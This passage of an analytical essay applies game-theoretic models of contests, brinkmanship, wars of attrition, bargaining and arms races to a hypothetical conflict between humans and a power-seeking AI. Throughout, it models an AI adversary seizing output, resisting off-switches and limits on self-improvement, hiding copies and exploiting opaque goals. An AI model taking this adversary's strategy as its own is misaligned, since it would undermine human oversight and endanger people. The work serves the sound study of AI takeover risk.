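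If the side with 140 units in the basic model were totally motivated and put everything into arms, the side with 60 would arm with about 27. The totally motivated side would get 84% of the output instead of 50%, but output would fall from 100 to 33, so it would have 27 units to consume instead of 50. The other side would be left with about 5. Total motivation wins more power here but makes both sides poorer, so only a player that does not mind being poor would choose it.

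It gives a smaller advantage to the poorer side, which was already close to its limit. Arming with all 60 units instead of 50 raises that side's share from 50% to 55% and lowers its income by only half a unit.

### What this offers humans

In these models, a rival that is better than humans at producing is less of a threat than one that is better at fighting. If an AI is b times as good as humans at fighting and g times as productive per unit of resources, the ratio of its share of output to the human share is √(b/g). An AI four times as good at both would get only half of the output, because the resources it spent on fighting would be so much more valuable in production.

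Humans would still have to arm themselves to get a share of the output. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources, and the AI is four times better at both fighting and producing. Humans would need 125 units of arms to hold the AI to half of the output. They have only 100, so they put everything into arms, produce nothing and get 45% of what the AI produces. That gives them 124 units, more than the 100 they could make alone in safety. The AI puts 31 units into arms and gets 153. If the AI's fighting skill rises to eight times the human level, human income falls to 100. At a hundred times, it falls to 36, and humans would do far better in safe isolation, if that were possible.

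The favourable numbers depend on humans being able to seize and use what the AI makes. If the AI produced mainly things useful to itself, or kept its output out of reach, there would be little in the common pool, and humans who had stopped producing would go hungry. Most of the result also depends on low decisiveness, as the 140 and 60 example shows. The model treats a 45% chance of getting everything as equal to a certain 45% share, which is wrong for people who would not survive losing.

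If fighting destroyed half of the output, humans in the example would get 62 units instead of 124. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that expecting to lose a fixed fraction does not lead either side to arm less, because the loss lowers the gains and the costs of arming equally. The two sides could avoid the destruction by dividing the output according to their strength, but each would keep the same arms to hold the other to the division. Chang and Luo, in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, assume instead that heavier arms destroy more. In their model, two equal sides arm more to guard a settlement than to fight, and they do better by fighting if the destruction is mild enough.

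## Models of threats and endurance with commitment on one side

Effort decides the contests described so far, but a side can also win by making itself unable to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose the weaker driver in the earlier game of chicken visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The stronger driver must then either yield, for a payoff of 1, or crash, for 0. The stronger driver yields, and would do so even with a faster car, so the weaker driver gets 5.

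In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it happen and can still turn. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Many threats of mutual disaster are hard to believe, because carrying them out would also ruin whoever made them. Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, in which a side deliberately creates a danger that nobody fully controls and lets it grow until someone backs down. Some arithmetic shows who has the advantage. Let winning be worth V, backing down 0, and disaster −D. A side that expects its opponent to back down unless disaster comes first should hold on as long as the risk of disaster, p, satisfies

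(1 − p)V > pD, or p < V/(V + D)

If each side would lose 96 in a disaster, a side with a stake of 4 will accept a risk of up to 4%, and a side with a stake of 1 only about 1%. They would accept the same risk if the side with the larger stake would lose four times as much as the other. A partly motivated player is therefore at a disadvantage here for two reasons. It values the prize less because it has other aims, and a disaster would also destroy the other things it cares about.

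### Waiting for the other side to quit

Chicken is over in an instant, whereas in a war of attrition both sides lose something for as long as the contest lasts, and whoever holds out longer wins the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. As Myatt (2005) points out in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, only the ratio of the stake to the rate of loss matters to each player, so the effective stake plays the same role as in the contests above. For example, a keener side might have a stake of 4 and a less keen side a stake of 1, with each losing 1 per unit of time and both knowing all of this.

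The war of attrition has many equilibria, which Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) describe in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*. In some of them, one side quits at once because it expects the other to hold out forever. Given that expectation, quitting is its best reply even if it wants the prize more than its opponent does, and the opponent never has to bear the losses of holding out.

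In other equilibria, both sides hold out for a random length of time. Their rates of quitting follow from three steps:

1. Holding out for a short extra time, dt, costs a side dt.
2. If its opponent quits at a rate of λ per unit of time, the side wins during that interval with probability λdt, which is worth λV dt.
3. A side chooses at random only if it is indifferent between staying and quitting, so λV = 1 and the opponent's rate must be λ = 1/V.

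Each side's rate of quitting therefore depends on the other side's stake. The keener side quits at a rate of 1/1 = 1 and the less keen side at a rate of 1/4, so the keener side loses four times in five. In Tullock's lottery with the same stakes, the keener side won four times in five. The fight lasts 0.8 units of time on average, which uses up everything either side can expect to win (0.2 × 4 for the keener side and 0.8 × 1 for the other).

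Myatt calls this equilibrium quirky. It depends on everyone being certain that nobody will hold out forever, so a partially motivated player should not take comfort from it.

### A small chance that a side will never yield

Suppose instead that each side has a small chance of being a committed type, a player who never gives way. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, attribute such behaviour to low costs. Two firms are losing money in a market that may support only one of them, and each knows its own costs but not its rival's. With some probability, a firm's costs are so low that it does best to stay whatever its rival does. This possibility reduces the many equilibria to one. The longer the rival stays, the more pessimistic a firm grows about it. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, add an "irrational" strategy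 for each player and show that this can select the equilibrium in which the weaker player concedes immediately.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) gives a way to calculate how often that happens. In this example, the stakes are still 4 and 1, and each side has a 1% chance of being committed.

1. The rates of quitting stay at 1 and 1/4, since each side still has to keep the other indifferent.
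2. Only uncommitted players quit, so a side looks more likely to be committed the longer it lasts. A side that quits at rate λ is still there at time t with probability e^(−λt). If it is still there, the chance that it is committed is therefore 0.01 × e^(λt).
3. That chance reaches 100% at time ln(100)/λ, which is 4.6 for the keener side and 18.4 for the less keen side.
4. Both sides have to reach 100% at the same moment. If the keener side got there first, an uncommitted opponent would give up on the spot. Just before that moment, the keener side would wait for its opponent to give up instead of quitting itself, which contradicts step 1.
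5. The less keen side therefore has to catch up at the start, by quitting at once so often that any player who stays looks much more likely to be committed. To reach 100% at time 4.6, it must begin at 100^(−1/4), or 31.6%. Only 1% of such players are committed, so only 0.01/0.316, or 3.2%, can stay. The other 96.8% quit at once.

The keener side now gets an average of 3.87 out of a possible 4, and an uncommitted opponent has an expected payoff of zero. The keener side's fast rate of quitting now helps it, because an uncommitted keen player would soon have quit, so one that stays soon looks committed.

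To draw level, the less keen side would need a 31.6% chance of being committed. More generally, it draws level when z₂ = z₁^(V₂/V₁), where z₁ and z₂ are the chances that the keener and the less keen side are committed. Each side has a 1% chance of being committed in the table's middle column, but only the keener side does in the last column.

| Keener side's stake, as a multiple of the other's | How often the less keen side quits at once | Chance of being committed that the less keen side needs to draw level |
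|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 97% | 32% |
| 10 | 98% | 63% |

A modest gap in motivation settles most of these fights before they start, especially when commitment is rare. If each side has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being committed, and the stakes are 4 for the keener side and 1 for the other, the less keen side quits at once 99.9% of the time. A higher chance of being committed can make up for weaker motivation. With the same stakes, if the less keen side has a 50% chance of being committed and the keener side has a 1% chance, the keener side quits at once 84% of the time.

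Abreu and Gul study two parties who divide a prize. Impatience replaces the cost of delay, and each party first announces the share it will insist on. A greedy demand weakens the party that makes it. Suppose one party is four times as impatient as the other. If the patient party insists on 90% and the impatient party on 30%, with a 1% chance of commitment on each side, then by their formula the patient party gives in at once 86% of the time. With many possible demands and a very small chance of commitment, the shares are inversely proportional to impatience, so the impatient party gets 20%. This is much better for the weaker party than its prospects in a fight over the whole prize, but the prize has to be divisible and both parties have to keep to the division.

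### When neither side knows the other's stake

Rivals rarely know each other's stakes exactly. According to the University of Maryland lecture slide *Asymmetric war-of-attrition*, the animal with the larger ratio of stake to cost will win, but the animals may not know which one that is.

*The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) models players who know only their own stakes. To rule out empty threats to fight forever, it adds either a small chance that a player really will fight forever or a distant deadline. As that addition becomes negligible, the side that looked weaker beforehand almost always gives up at once, even when it values the prize more. A player's strength here depends on how likely the other side thinks it is to have an extremely high stake, and greater uncertainty about a player tends to make it stronger. An AI whose goals nobody could read might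 therefore benefit more than humans, whose wish to stay alive is well known.

The weaker-looking side gives up instantly only if the addition is very small. In one of the 2005 paper's examples, the stakes average 1 for the stronger-looking side and 2/3 for the weaker-looking side, and the deadline is 10 units of time away. A weaker-looking player with the median stake for its side has a 37% chance of having the higher stake, and still wins 15% of the time.

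Real wars also last longer than the simple prediction of instant surrender. In *What Determines the Duration of War*, Briffa (2014) applied a test from research on animal fights to 44 wars between pairs of states since 1823. If losers gave up after comparing their own strength with their opponent's, wars with stronger winners should have been shorter. They were longer, and so were wars with stronger losers. This suggests that losers held out until they reached their own limit. But Briffa measured population, energy use and military strength, so the test provides little evidence about which side wanted to win more.

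In a war of attrition, no player can end the wait by attacking. *Fight or Flight*, by van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven, adds that option and an extra reward for a player whose opponent flees without a battle. When the reward is moderate, weaker players flee before others fight. A weaker side that relies on patience should therefore consider whether its opponent can attack instead of waiting. Weak states that outlasted strong ones usually faced opponents that could not or would not destroy them.

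### How a partly motivated side can commit itself

A player that would rather give up than suffer heavy losses can still commit itself to holding out by setting up an automatic response, making a public pledge, or handing the decision to someone more willing to hold out.

An automatic response removes the choice. Schelling's example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was the American garrison in West Berlin, which was too small to stop a Soviet attack but large enough that its destruction would have drawn the United States into a war. The price is the risk of accidents. In chicken, a bound driver gets 5 instead of the 1 it would get by yielding. If a crash were worth −100 instead of 0, binding would be worthwhile only if the chance of a false alarm, a, satisfied

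5(1 − a) − 100a > 1, or a < 3.8%

An automatic response system with a 1% risk of misfiring each year would have a 26% chance of misfiring at least once within 30 years. The system also has to be protected from the opponent. A less capable side has to reveal enough about the system to be believed, and a more capable opponent might use that information to disable it.

A public pledge leaves a side free to yield but adds a penalty for doing so, for instance because a leader who breaks the pledge will lose office. In the war of attrition, this penalty raises the side's stake, since a player who holds out successfully now wins the prize and also avoids the penalty. Suppose the less keen side, with a stake of 1, makes a pledge that carries a penalty of 3 if broken. Its stake rises to 4, equal to its opponent's. But neither side now quits at the start, and the fight uses up whatever either could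 gain, so the pledging side expects to lose 3, the same as if it broke the pledge immediately. Without the pledge, its expected payoff would have been 0.

A penalty of 9 for breaking the pledge raises the pledging side's stake from 1 to 10, well above its opponent's 4. With a 1% chance of commitment on each side, the opponent now quits at once 94% of the time, and the pledging side gains 0.37 on average. A pledge with too small a penalty is worse than none, because the side that made it still usually yields and incurs the penalty as well. *Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game* uses a different model and finds that a hawkish tone may help only if the parties could end the dispute with a costly war or strike, and that a dovish tone can be better elsewhere.

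Delegation gives the decision to somebody who cares more about winning or suffers less from the fight. Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli study such leaders in *Political Bias and War* (2007). A leader is biased if his share of the country's gains from war is larger than his share of its costs. Two countries with unbiased leaders can always find a payment that avoids war, if they can enforce the deal. A country may prefer a biased leader because a neighbour will pay more to keep him peaceful. But if the leaders are biased enough, no payment satisfies both and the countries fight.

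In Tullock's lottery, delegation to an enthusiast helps the stronger side and hurts the weaker one. Take stakes of 1 and 4 and a unit cost of 1. If the weaker side appoints a delegate with a stake of d and pays for the delegate's effort, then

chance of winning: p = d/(d + 4)

cost of effort = 4p²

weaker side's payoff = p − 4p²

| Weaker side's delegate | Chance of winning | Cost of effort | Weaker side's payoff |
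|---|---|---|---|
| Less keen than the weaker side (d = 0.57) | 12.5% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| As keen as the weaker side (d = 1) | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| As keen as the opponent (d = 4) | 50% | 1.00 | −0.50 |

The weaker side does best with a delegate who is less keen than itself. An enthusiast would win half the time, but only through effort worth as much as the whole prize. The stronger side gains from an enthusiast, and a delegate ten times as keen as itself would raise its payoff from 64% to 74% of its stake. The results differ because, as Nti found, a favourite fights harder against a keener rival, while an underdog fights less hard. In chicken and the war of attrition, the opponent can only stay or yield, so a weaker side can gain by committing itself. Before doing so in any contest, it needs to know whether its opponent could respond by escalating.

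A delegate also has aims of its own. A general who values victory for its own sake will keep fighting after the country would prefer to stop, and may refuse to give back the powers it lent him. Humans who put a very determined AI in charge of resisting another AI would face the same problem, and might be unable to dismiss their own AI.

All three methods become dangerous when both sides use them. In the war of attrition, one fight in 10,000 never ends if each side has a 1% chance of being committed, and one in four never ends if each has a 50% chance. In *All-in Fighting*, Barbieri and Serena study a series of battles in which some players are automatons that always fight with everything they have. Ordinary players copy the automatons in early battles to frighten later rivals. An ordinary player gains from a reputation for fighting this way only if no one else has it, so players who share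 the reputation may wear each other down to become the only one with it.

### Whether total motivation works like commitment

A totally motivated player, which wants only power, differs from a committed type, though the two are easy to confuse. A committed type holds out whatever happens, whereas a totally motivated player will give up one prize if holding out would lose it more power elsewhere. Because it has no other aims that the fight could damage, its effective stake may be very high, but the stake is unlimited only if it loses no power by delaying. In that case it resembles Fudenberg and Tirole's low-cost firm, which never has a reason to leave. Threatening to destroy an AI that wanted only power could therefore work, since a destroyed AI has no power, but threatening to harm something it didn't care about would not.

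Even a player that never yields gains nothing from its commitment if its opponent doesn't know about it. In the version of chicken above, there is an equilibrium in which each driver stands firm two thirds of the time and gets 5/3 on average. Suppose one driver cannot yield, but its opponent takes it for an ordinary player and still stands firm two thirds of the time. The committed driver gets 5 in the other third of cases, so it still averages 5/3, but the chance of a crash rises from 44% to 67%. If the opponent knew about the commitment, it would yield, and the committed driver would get 5 every time.

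The opponent must also have something to gain by yielding. Suppose that yielding to the stronger side is worth −1 to the weaker side instead of 1, because the winner would take everything, while a crash is still worth 0. The weaker side will then stand firm even if it knows the other side will never yield. Both get 0, and the committed player would have got 1 by yielding. Commitment helps the stronger side only if yielding leaves the weaker side better off than a crash would, and if the weaker side can trust the winner not to demand more later. That trust is difficult if the winner will be even stronger next year.

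## Bargaining models and when a deal with a stronger party can hold

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Fearon (1995) uses this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to show that some division of the prize is nearly always better for both sides than fighting, and then asks why wars happen anyway.

In Fearon's model, the winner of a war takes the whole prize, which has a value of 1, and both sides pay for the war. Suppose humans have a 0.2 chance of winning, and that war would cost them 0.1 and the adversary 0.05:

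value of war to humans = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10

value of war to the adversary = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75

Humans prefer any share above 0.10 to fighting. The adversary prefers to settle if it keeps more than 0.75, so it will concede up to 0.25. Human shares between 0.10 and 0.25 form the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war. Its width, 0.15, is the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting.

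Where the deal falls within the range depends on who can make a final offer. If the adversary can, it offers 0.10 and humans do no better than they would in a war. If humans can, they get 0.25.

The most that humans can get from a deal is their chance of winning a war plus the adversary's cost of fighting it. If the adversary would win 99% of the time, at a cost of 1% of what is at stake, humans can get at most 2%. That share approaches zero as humans' chance of winning and the adversary's cost fall. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to AI systems about as powerful as humans, and leaves out far stronger ones because they would have no need to bargain.

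A side that almost never wins can still do well if the adversary would lose a lot by fighting it. If humans had a 2% chance of victory and the adversary would lose 0.30 in the war, humans could get up to 0.32. But the lower limit depends on what humans would get from fighting, which is zero here, so an adversary that makes the final offer can still leave them nothing.

### Wanting more and wanting everything

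Fearon measures a player's cost of war relative to how much it values the prize, so a player that values the prize more has a lower cost. If the adversary in the first example valued the prize twice as much, its cost would fall from 0.05 to 0.025 and it would concede up to 0.225. If the value it placed on the prize grew without limit, it would still concede up to 0.20. Such a totally motivated adversary drives a harder bargain, but it still prefers a deal to a war it might lose.

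The result changes if motivation affects how much a player values part of the prize compared with the whole. If humans value a share at its square root, as in the earlier example of diminishing value, they will settle for as little as 1% of the prize, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.10, which is the value they place on war.

The adversary's preferences could curve in either direction. The table assumes that humans value each share at its size and so require 10%.

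| Adversary's value for a share x | What half of the prize is worth to it, compared with the whole | Largest human share it will accept | Deals that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 71% | 44% | 10% to 44% |
| x | 50% | 25% | 10% to 25% |
| x² | 25% | 13% | 10% to 13% |
| x⁴ | 6% | 6.9% | None |

In the last row, the adversary needs at least 93.1% of the prize, the share whose fourth power is 0.75. It therefore concedes less than 7%, and no division satisfies both sides. An adversary might have such preferences if its goal required complete control, or if it saw any surviving rival as a threat. If humans valued shares at their square root, deals giving them between 1% and 6.9% would be possible again, so partial motivation on the human side could preserve peace, though humans would give up at least 93% of the prize.

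Fearon assumes that neither side has preferences like those in the last two rows. He argues that a leader with such preferences would be like a compulsive gambler, and that few leaders have been, with Hitler as a possible exception, because leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they have. That is little evidence about what an AI would prefer.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that even an all-or-nothing adversary should prefer a lottery to a war. If the two sides drew lots for the whole prize, with a 20% chance of humans winning, the adversary's expected payoff would be 0.80 instead of the 0.75 it expects from war, and humans would expect 0.20 instead of 0.10. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result. If humans won the draw, the adversary would have nothing and could get 0.75 by fighting. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration,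 which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

### Disagreement and bluffing

Both sides also have to know roughly how a war would turn out. If humans thought their chance of winning was 40%, while the adversary still put it at 20%, humans would demand at least 0.30 and the adversary would offer at most 0.25, so they could not reach a deal.

In principle, the two sides could compare what they know and settle the disagreement. Fearon argues that they often can't, because each gains by misleading the other. Suppose the adversary makes a final offer without knowing whether war would cost humans 0.10 or only 0.02. Humans with the higher cost would accept 0.10, while those with the lower cost would hold out for 0.18. An offer of 0.18 is safe and leaves the adversary with 0.82. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that humans have the higher cost, an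 offer of 0.10 gives it an average of

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.84

The adversary therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 40% chance of war. Humans can't prevent this by saying that war would do them little harm, since they would say so whether or not it was true. They need a signal burdensome enough that humans who were bluffing wouldn't send it, such as mobilising troops, but such signals can raise the risk of war.

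A side that is stronger than it looks may be unable to prove its strength without giving up the advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Fearon reports that most historians think Japan would have compromised. But Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

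Goldstein expects such disagreements to be worse between humans and AI. Test scores don't translate into odds of winning a conflict, there has been no earlier war to learn from, and people may assume that an AI could never be a serious opponent.

Uncertainty doesn't always lead to war, nor does it fully explain why wars happen. *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of Fearon's theory, argues that the conditions he describes are necessary for war but don't guarantee it, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Powell objects that some wars begin as uncertainty fades. By 1939, Britain was increasingly sure that it faced a German leader whom it would rather fight than satisfy. More information about a totally motivated opponent could likewise make war more likely.

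### Why a declining side may attack first

Two sides can agree about everything and still fight if one of them will later gain by breaking the deal. This is a commitment problem, and it is most severe when power is shifting.

Suppose the prize yields 1 unit a year, and both sides value each year's yield at 0.9 times the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.9). The whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. If there is a war, humans lose 1 unit and the adversary loses 0.5, whoever wins. The winner gets the whole yield from then on. Humans have a 0.6 chance of winning this year but only a 0.1 chance from next year on.

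1. If they fight now, humans expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 units and the adversary expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5.
2. A permanent split of 60% for humans and 40% for the adversary would give them 6 and 4, which is better for both.
3. Next year, war will be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5 units to the adversary. It will then insist on at least 85% of each year's yield, leaving humans at most 15%.
4. The most it can credibly offer today is therefore all of this year's yield and 15% of the yield in later years. That is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 units to humans.
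5. Humans expect 5 units from fighting now, so they attack.

The war leaves the two sides with a total of 8.5 units instead of 10. Fearon stresses that a declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It need not expect a later attack or think that the rival is malicious. His example is Russia before 1914, which could not credibly promise to restrain its policy in the Balkans after its army had grown.

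Powell generalizes the comparison. A deal fails if the rising side's gain in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the gain is 0.9 × 8.5 − 3.5 = 4.15 and the saving is only 1.5.

Slower change can make a deal possible. If humans' chance of winning a war fell by 5 percentage points a year for ten years, the adversary could keep the peace by giving them 95% of the yield in the first year, 90% in the second, and so on down to 50% in the tenth. Humans would never gain by attacking. But after the tenth year, a war would be worth nothing to them, and an adversary that made the final offers would give them nothing.

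The adversary might do better to limit its own growth. If its chance of winning rose from 40% to 45% and stayed there, humans would have no reason to attack, and the adversary would get about 5 units instead of the 3.5 it expects from war. Fearon notes that rising powers sometimes, for this reason, let rivals make compensating gains. Goldstein similarly recommends capping growth in AI capabilities and restricting AI systems' ability to improve other AI systems. Such a limit has to be lasting and possible for humans to check.

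States competing over AI face the same problem with each other. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the problem contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

The advantage of striking first can also prevent a deal, even if power is otherwise stable. Suppose, in the original one-off bargain, that humans win 30% of the time if they attack first and 10% if the adversary does. Humans will keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.20, while the adversary will concede at most 0.15. No division holds if the advantage of surprise (here 20 percentage points) is larger than the combined cost of war (here 15). Repeated dealings don't help, because a side destroyed by a surprise attack can't retaliate.

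Commitment problems may also explain why so many enemies hardly negotiate. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon observes that leaders in many wars fight for a while to see whether they can win, and suggests that the deals they would prefer are sometimes unenforceable.

### Concessions that strengthen the other side

Giving up territory, computing power or control over an off-switch can make the next demand harder to resist. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it feared Stalin might use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that, according to Fearon, both sides wanted to avoid.

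Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, finds that such concessions need not cause war. If small transfers change the odds only slightly, the side that makes the demands can take a little at a time, never enough to be worth fighting over. When each side's chance of winning equals its share of resources, the size of each slice is

c(1 − δ)²

where c is the other side's cost of war and δ is the discount factor. Take the same cost of 1 unit and discount factor of 0.9, and suppose humans hold 20% of the resources. The adversary takes 1 percentage point each year for ten years. Humans then have 10%, and a war would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to them, so the adversary can demand everything that is left. Fearon observes that at some point a weak state prefers to give up its sovereignty quietly.

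If resources didn't affect power, the adversary would take 10 percentage points at once and then stop, leaving humans with 10% for good. Over time, both paths are worth 1 unit to humans, the same as fighting at the start. Refusing large demands and tolerating small ones would therefore slow humans' losses but not stop them.

The outcome is better for the weaker side if the odds of winning a war depend less on resources. Suppose each percentage point of resources changes the odds by only half a point, so that humans with 20% of the resources have a 35% chance of winning. Fearon calls this defence dominance. War is worth 2.5 units to humans and their current share is worth 2, so the adversary has to give them more, and their share rises gradually towards 30%. Under offence dominance, where each percentage point of resources changes the odds by more than a point, a side that starts clearly weaker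 loses everything or nearly everything.

Bargaining can again end in war if a single concession, such as control of a mountain pass, abruptly raises the recipient's chance of winning. In Fearon's model, any such jump can lead to war if both sides care enough about the future. Powell shows that this result depends on how the model treats the losses from fighting. If war destroys a fixed fraction d of the prize, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to ensure war, or about 18 percentage points when d is 15%.

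Goldstein thinks two likely disputes with AI systems, over self-improvement and over off-switches, have this form. Improving itself makes an AI stronger and accepting an off-switch makes it weaker, so any compromise over either changes the balance of power.

### What can hold a stronger side to a deal

A third party can enforce a deal if it can threaten a penalty larger than the gain from breaking the deal. In the example of declining power, the adversary could gain 6 units by breaking the 60–40 split next year, because humans would then give in to any demand. A court or an ally would therefore have to be able to impose a loss of more than 6 units. No one can enforce the deal if the adversary is more capable than every possible enforcer combined. Other AI systems might be able to enforce it if they were strong enough and had their own reasons to do so, such as protecting contracts and trade.

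When two sides deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of ending cooperation takes the place of an enforcer. That threat restrains the stronger side only while it needs something it can't just take. Repeated dealings can also make a deal harder to reach. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* treats agreement as two problems, first settling the terms and then enforcing them. If the sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, the terms are easier to enforce, but each side has more reason to hold out for better ones because they will last longer.

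Trading in small steps limits what either side can gain by cheating. If two sides exchange 100 units of goods in 100 instalments, either can steal only one instalment before the other stops. But this protection fails if the stronger side can seize the remaining 99, or if each instalment adds to its power.

A hostage is something the stronger side values and would lose if it broke the deal. Holding one can work despite a large gap in capability, because destroying something is often easier than winning a war. But it only works if the stronger side can't rescue, replace or hide the hostage. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians or cities to threaten, and that their data centres may stand inside human cities. An AI that keeps copies of itself elsewhere would also lose little if humans destroyed one of them.

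Another drawback of the ability to retaliate is that the stronger side has to keep guarding against it. Powell shows that a state may attack if permanent deterrence would cost more than trying to remove the threat. President Eisenhower raised this option in 1953 when he considered the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. In the original example, the adversary would concede up to 0.25 of the prize. If a human deterrent raised the adversary's cost of war from 0.05 to 0.15, that limit would rise to 0.35. But if guarding against the deterrent also used up 0.30 of the prize, the limit would fall to 0.05 and no deal would satisfy both sides. A useful deterrent therefore has to raise the adversary's cost of war without adding much to its cost of keeping the peace.

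Slowing the shift in power does not require an enforcer once the gap is large, but humans have to secure limits on the adversary's growth before then. While humans can still credibly threaten to fight, a rising adversary has a reason to accept such limits. Once it is much stronger, it will keep to them only if removing them would take long enough for humans to notice and respond, or if the limits serve its other aims.

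## Arms race models and restraint towards a rival

If two sides don't agree on such limits in time, each side's new weapons give the other a reason to build more. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who served in a Quaker ambulance unit during the First World War, described this process with two equations, which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

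dy/dt = lx − by + h

x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The reaction terms, k and l, measure how strongly each side responds to the other's arms. The fatigue terms, a and b, measure how much the exhaustion caused by a side's existing arms discourages it from adding more. The grievances, g and h, are a constant push to arm, regardless of the rival's level of arms. In this model, a partially motivated side has a high fatigue term.

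Suppose both sides have a reaction of 0.8 and a grievance of 1, while the first side's fatigue is 2 and the second side's is 0.5. Arms stop changing when both equations equal zero:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) = 1.3/0.36 = 3.6

y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl) = 2.8/0.36 = 7.8

The race settles at these levels only because ab, the product of the fatigues (1.0), is larger than kl, the product of the reactions (0.64). If the second side's fatigue falls to 0.3, ab drops to 0.6 and both sides' arms grow without limit, even though the first side tires almost seven times as fast as the second. The first side could restore a limit by raising its own fatigue above 2.13. But a totally motivated second side would have zero fatigue, so ab would be zero and arms would grow without limit however high the first side's fatigue was.

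The first side can also respond less. If it cuts its reaction by half, to 0.4, while the second side's fatigue is 0.3, the first side's arms settle at 2.5 and the second's at 10. This ends the race but leaves the second side with four times as many arms as the first, compared with about two and a half times in the runaway race. If the second side had no fatigue, even ignoring its arms completely would only slow its buildup, which would continue at 1.4 units per unit of time.

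Slow reactions can upset a balance that would otherwise hold. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a Richardson model in which both sides act on outdated information. By their formula, the balance in their first example is stable only if the delay is shorter than 0.67 units of time, or eight months if the unit is a year. This limit is a third of what an earlier analysis had claimed. With a longer delay, arms levels swing more and more widely around the balance.

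### What Richardson's players leave out

Richardson described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". His players don't consider why a rival is arming or where the race is going, and they don't offer deals. They also can't decide to attack, so the model can't show whether a side with four times as many arms would use them. The model leaves out budgets too, though later economists often added them.

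The evidence for the equations is weak. Richardson compared them with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took its exponential growth as support. Smith points out that spending can grow in the same way without either side reacting to the other, for example because of a domestic arms industry or because both are responding to a third country. Most surveys find little evidence of stable equations of this kind. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Estimates of fatigue could also reflect bureaucratic inertia, so a low estimate would not show that a country wanted power more than its rival did.

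The model may not fit some technologies. If each addition to an arsenal makes the next one more valuable, the leader pulls further ahead, and the weaker side has a reason to switch to a different kind of weapon instead of competing with the leader on the same one.

### When fear alone drives a race

Two sides can end up in an arms race even if both would rather live in peace. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also seize German trade and colonies. Each side saw the other's fleet as a threat, whatever its owner intended.

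People caught in this dilemma often don't recognise it. Jervis cites a British army memo from 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building. It left out the case where neither did.

States fear a rival most when wrongly trusting it would be fatal. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, so it needs fewer arms and frightens its neighbours less. A weaker party that could be destroyed in one blow can't safely wait, so making it harder to destroy could calm both sides, provided the protection can't also be used to attack. Jervis notes that some American analysts around 1960 thought both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better.

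In the earlier stag hunt, a side that wants peace should attack only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to attack, so a small chance that its rival is aggressive wouldn't matter. The political scientist Andrew Kydd reached a similar result in 1997 with a model of "greedy" states, which want war, and "security seekers", which want peace. In his model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

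Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that this reassuring result can disappear if states differ by degrees in how nervous they are. The following numbers illustrate how:

1. Suppose 1% of governments would arm whatever their rival did.
2. Another 2% would arm if there were at least a 1% chance of facing an armed rival. Now 3% will arm.
3. Another 4% would arm if that chance were at least 3%. Now 7% will arm, which worries governments that were calm a moment ago.

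The spiral reaches every government if the share that would arm at a given risk of the rival arming is always larger than that risk. It stops early if there is a gap, such as when no other government would arm until the risk reached 10%. Two peaceful sides can therefore end up in a race even if neither thinks the other is probably aggressive, because each worries that the other is worried enough to arm.

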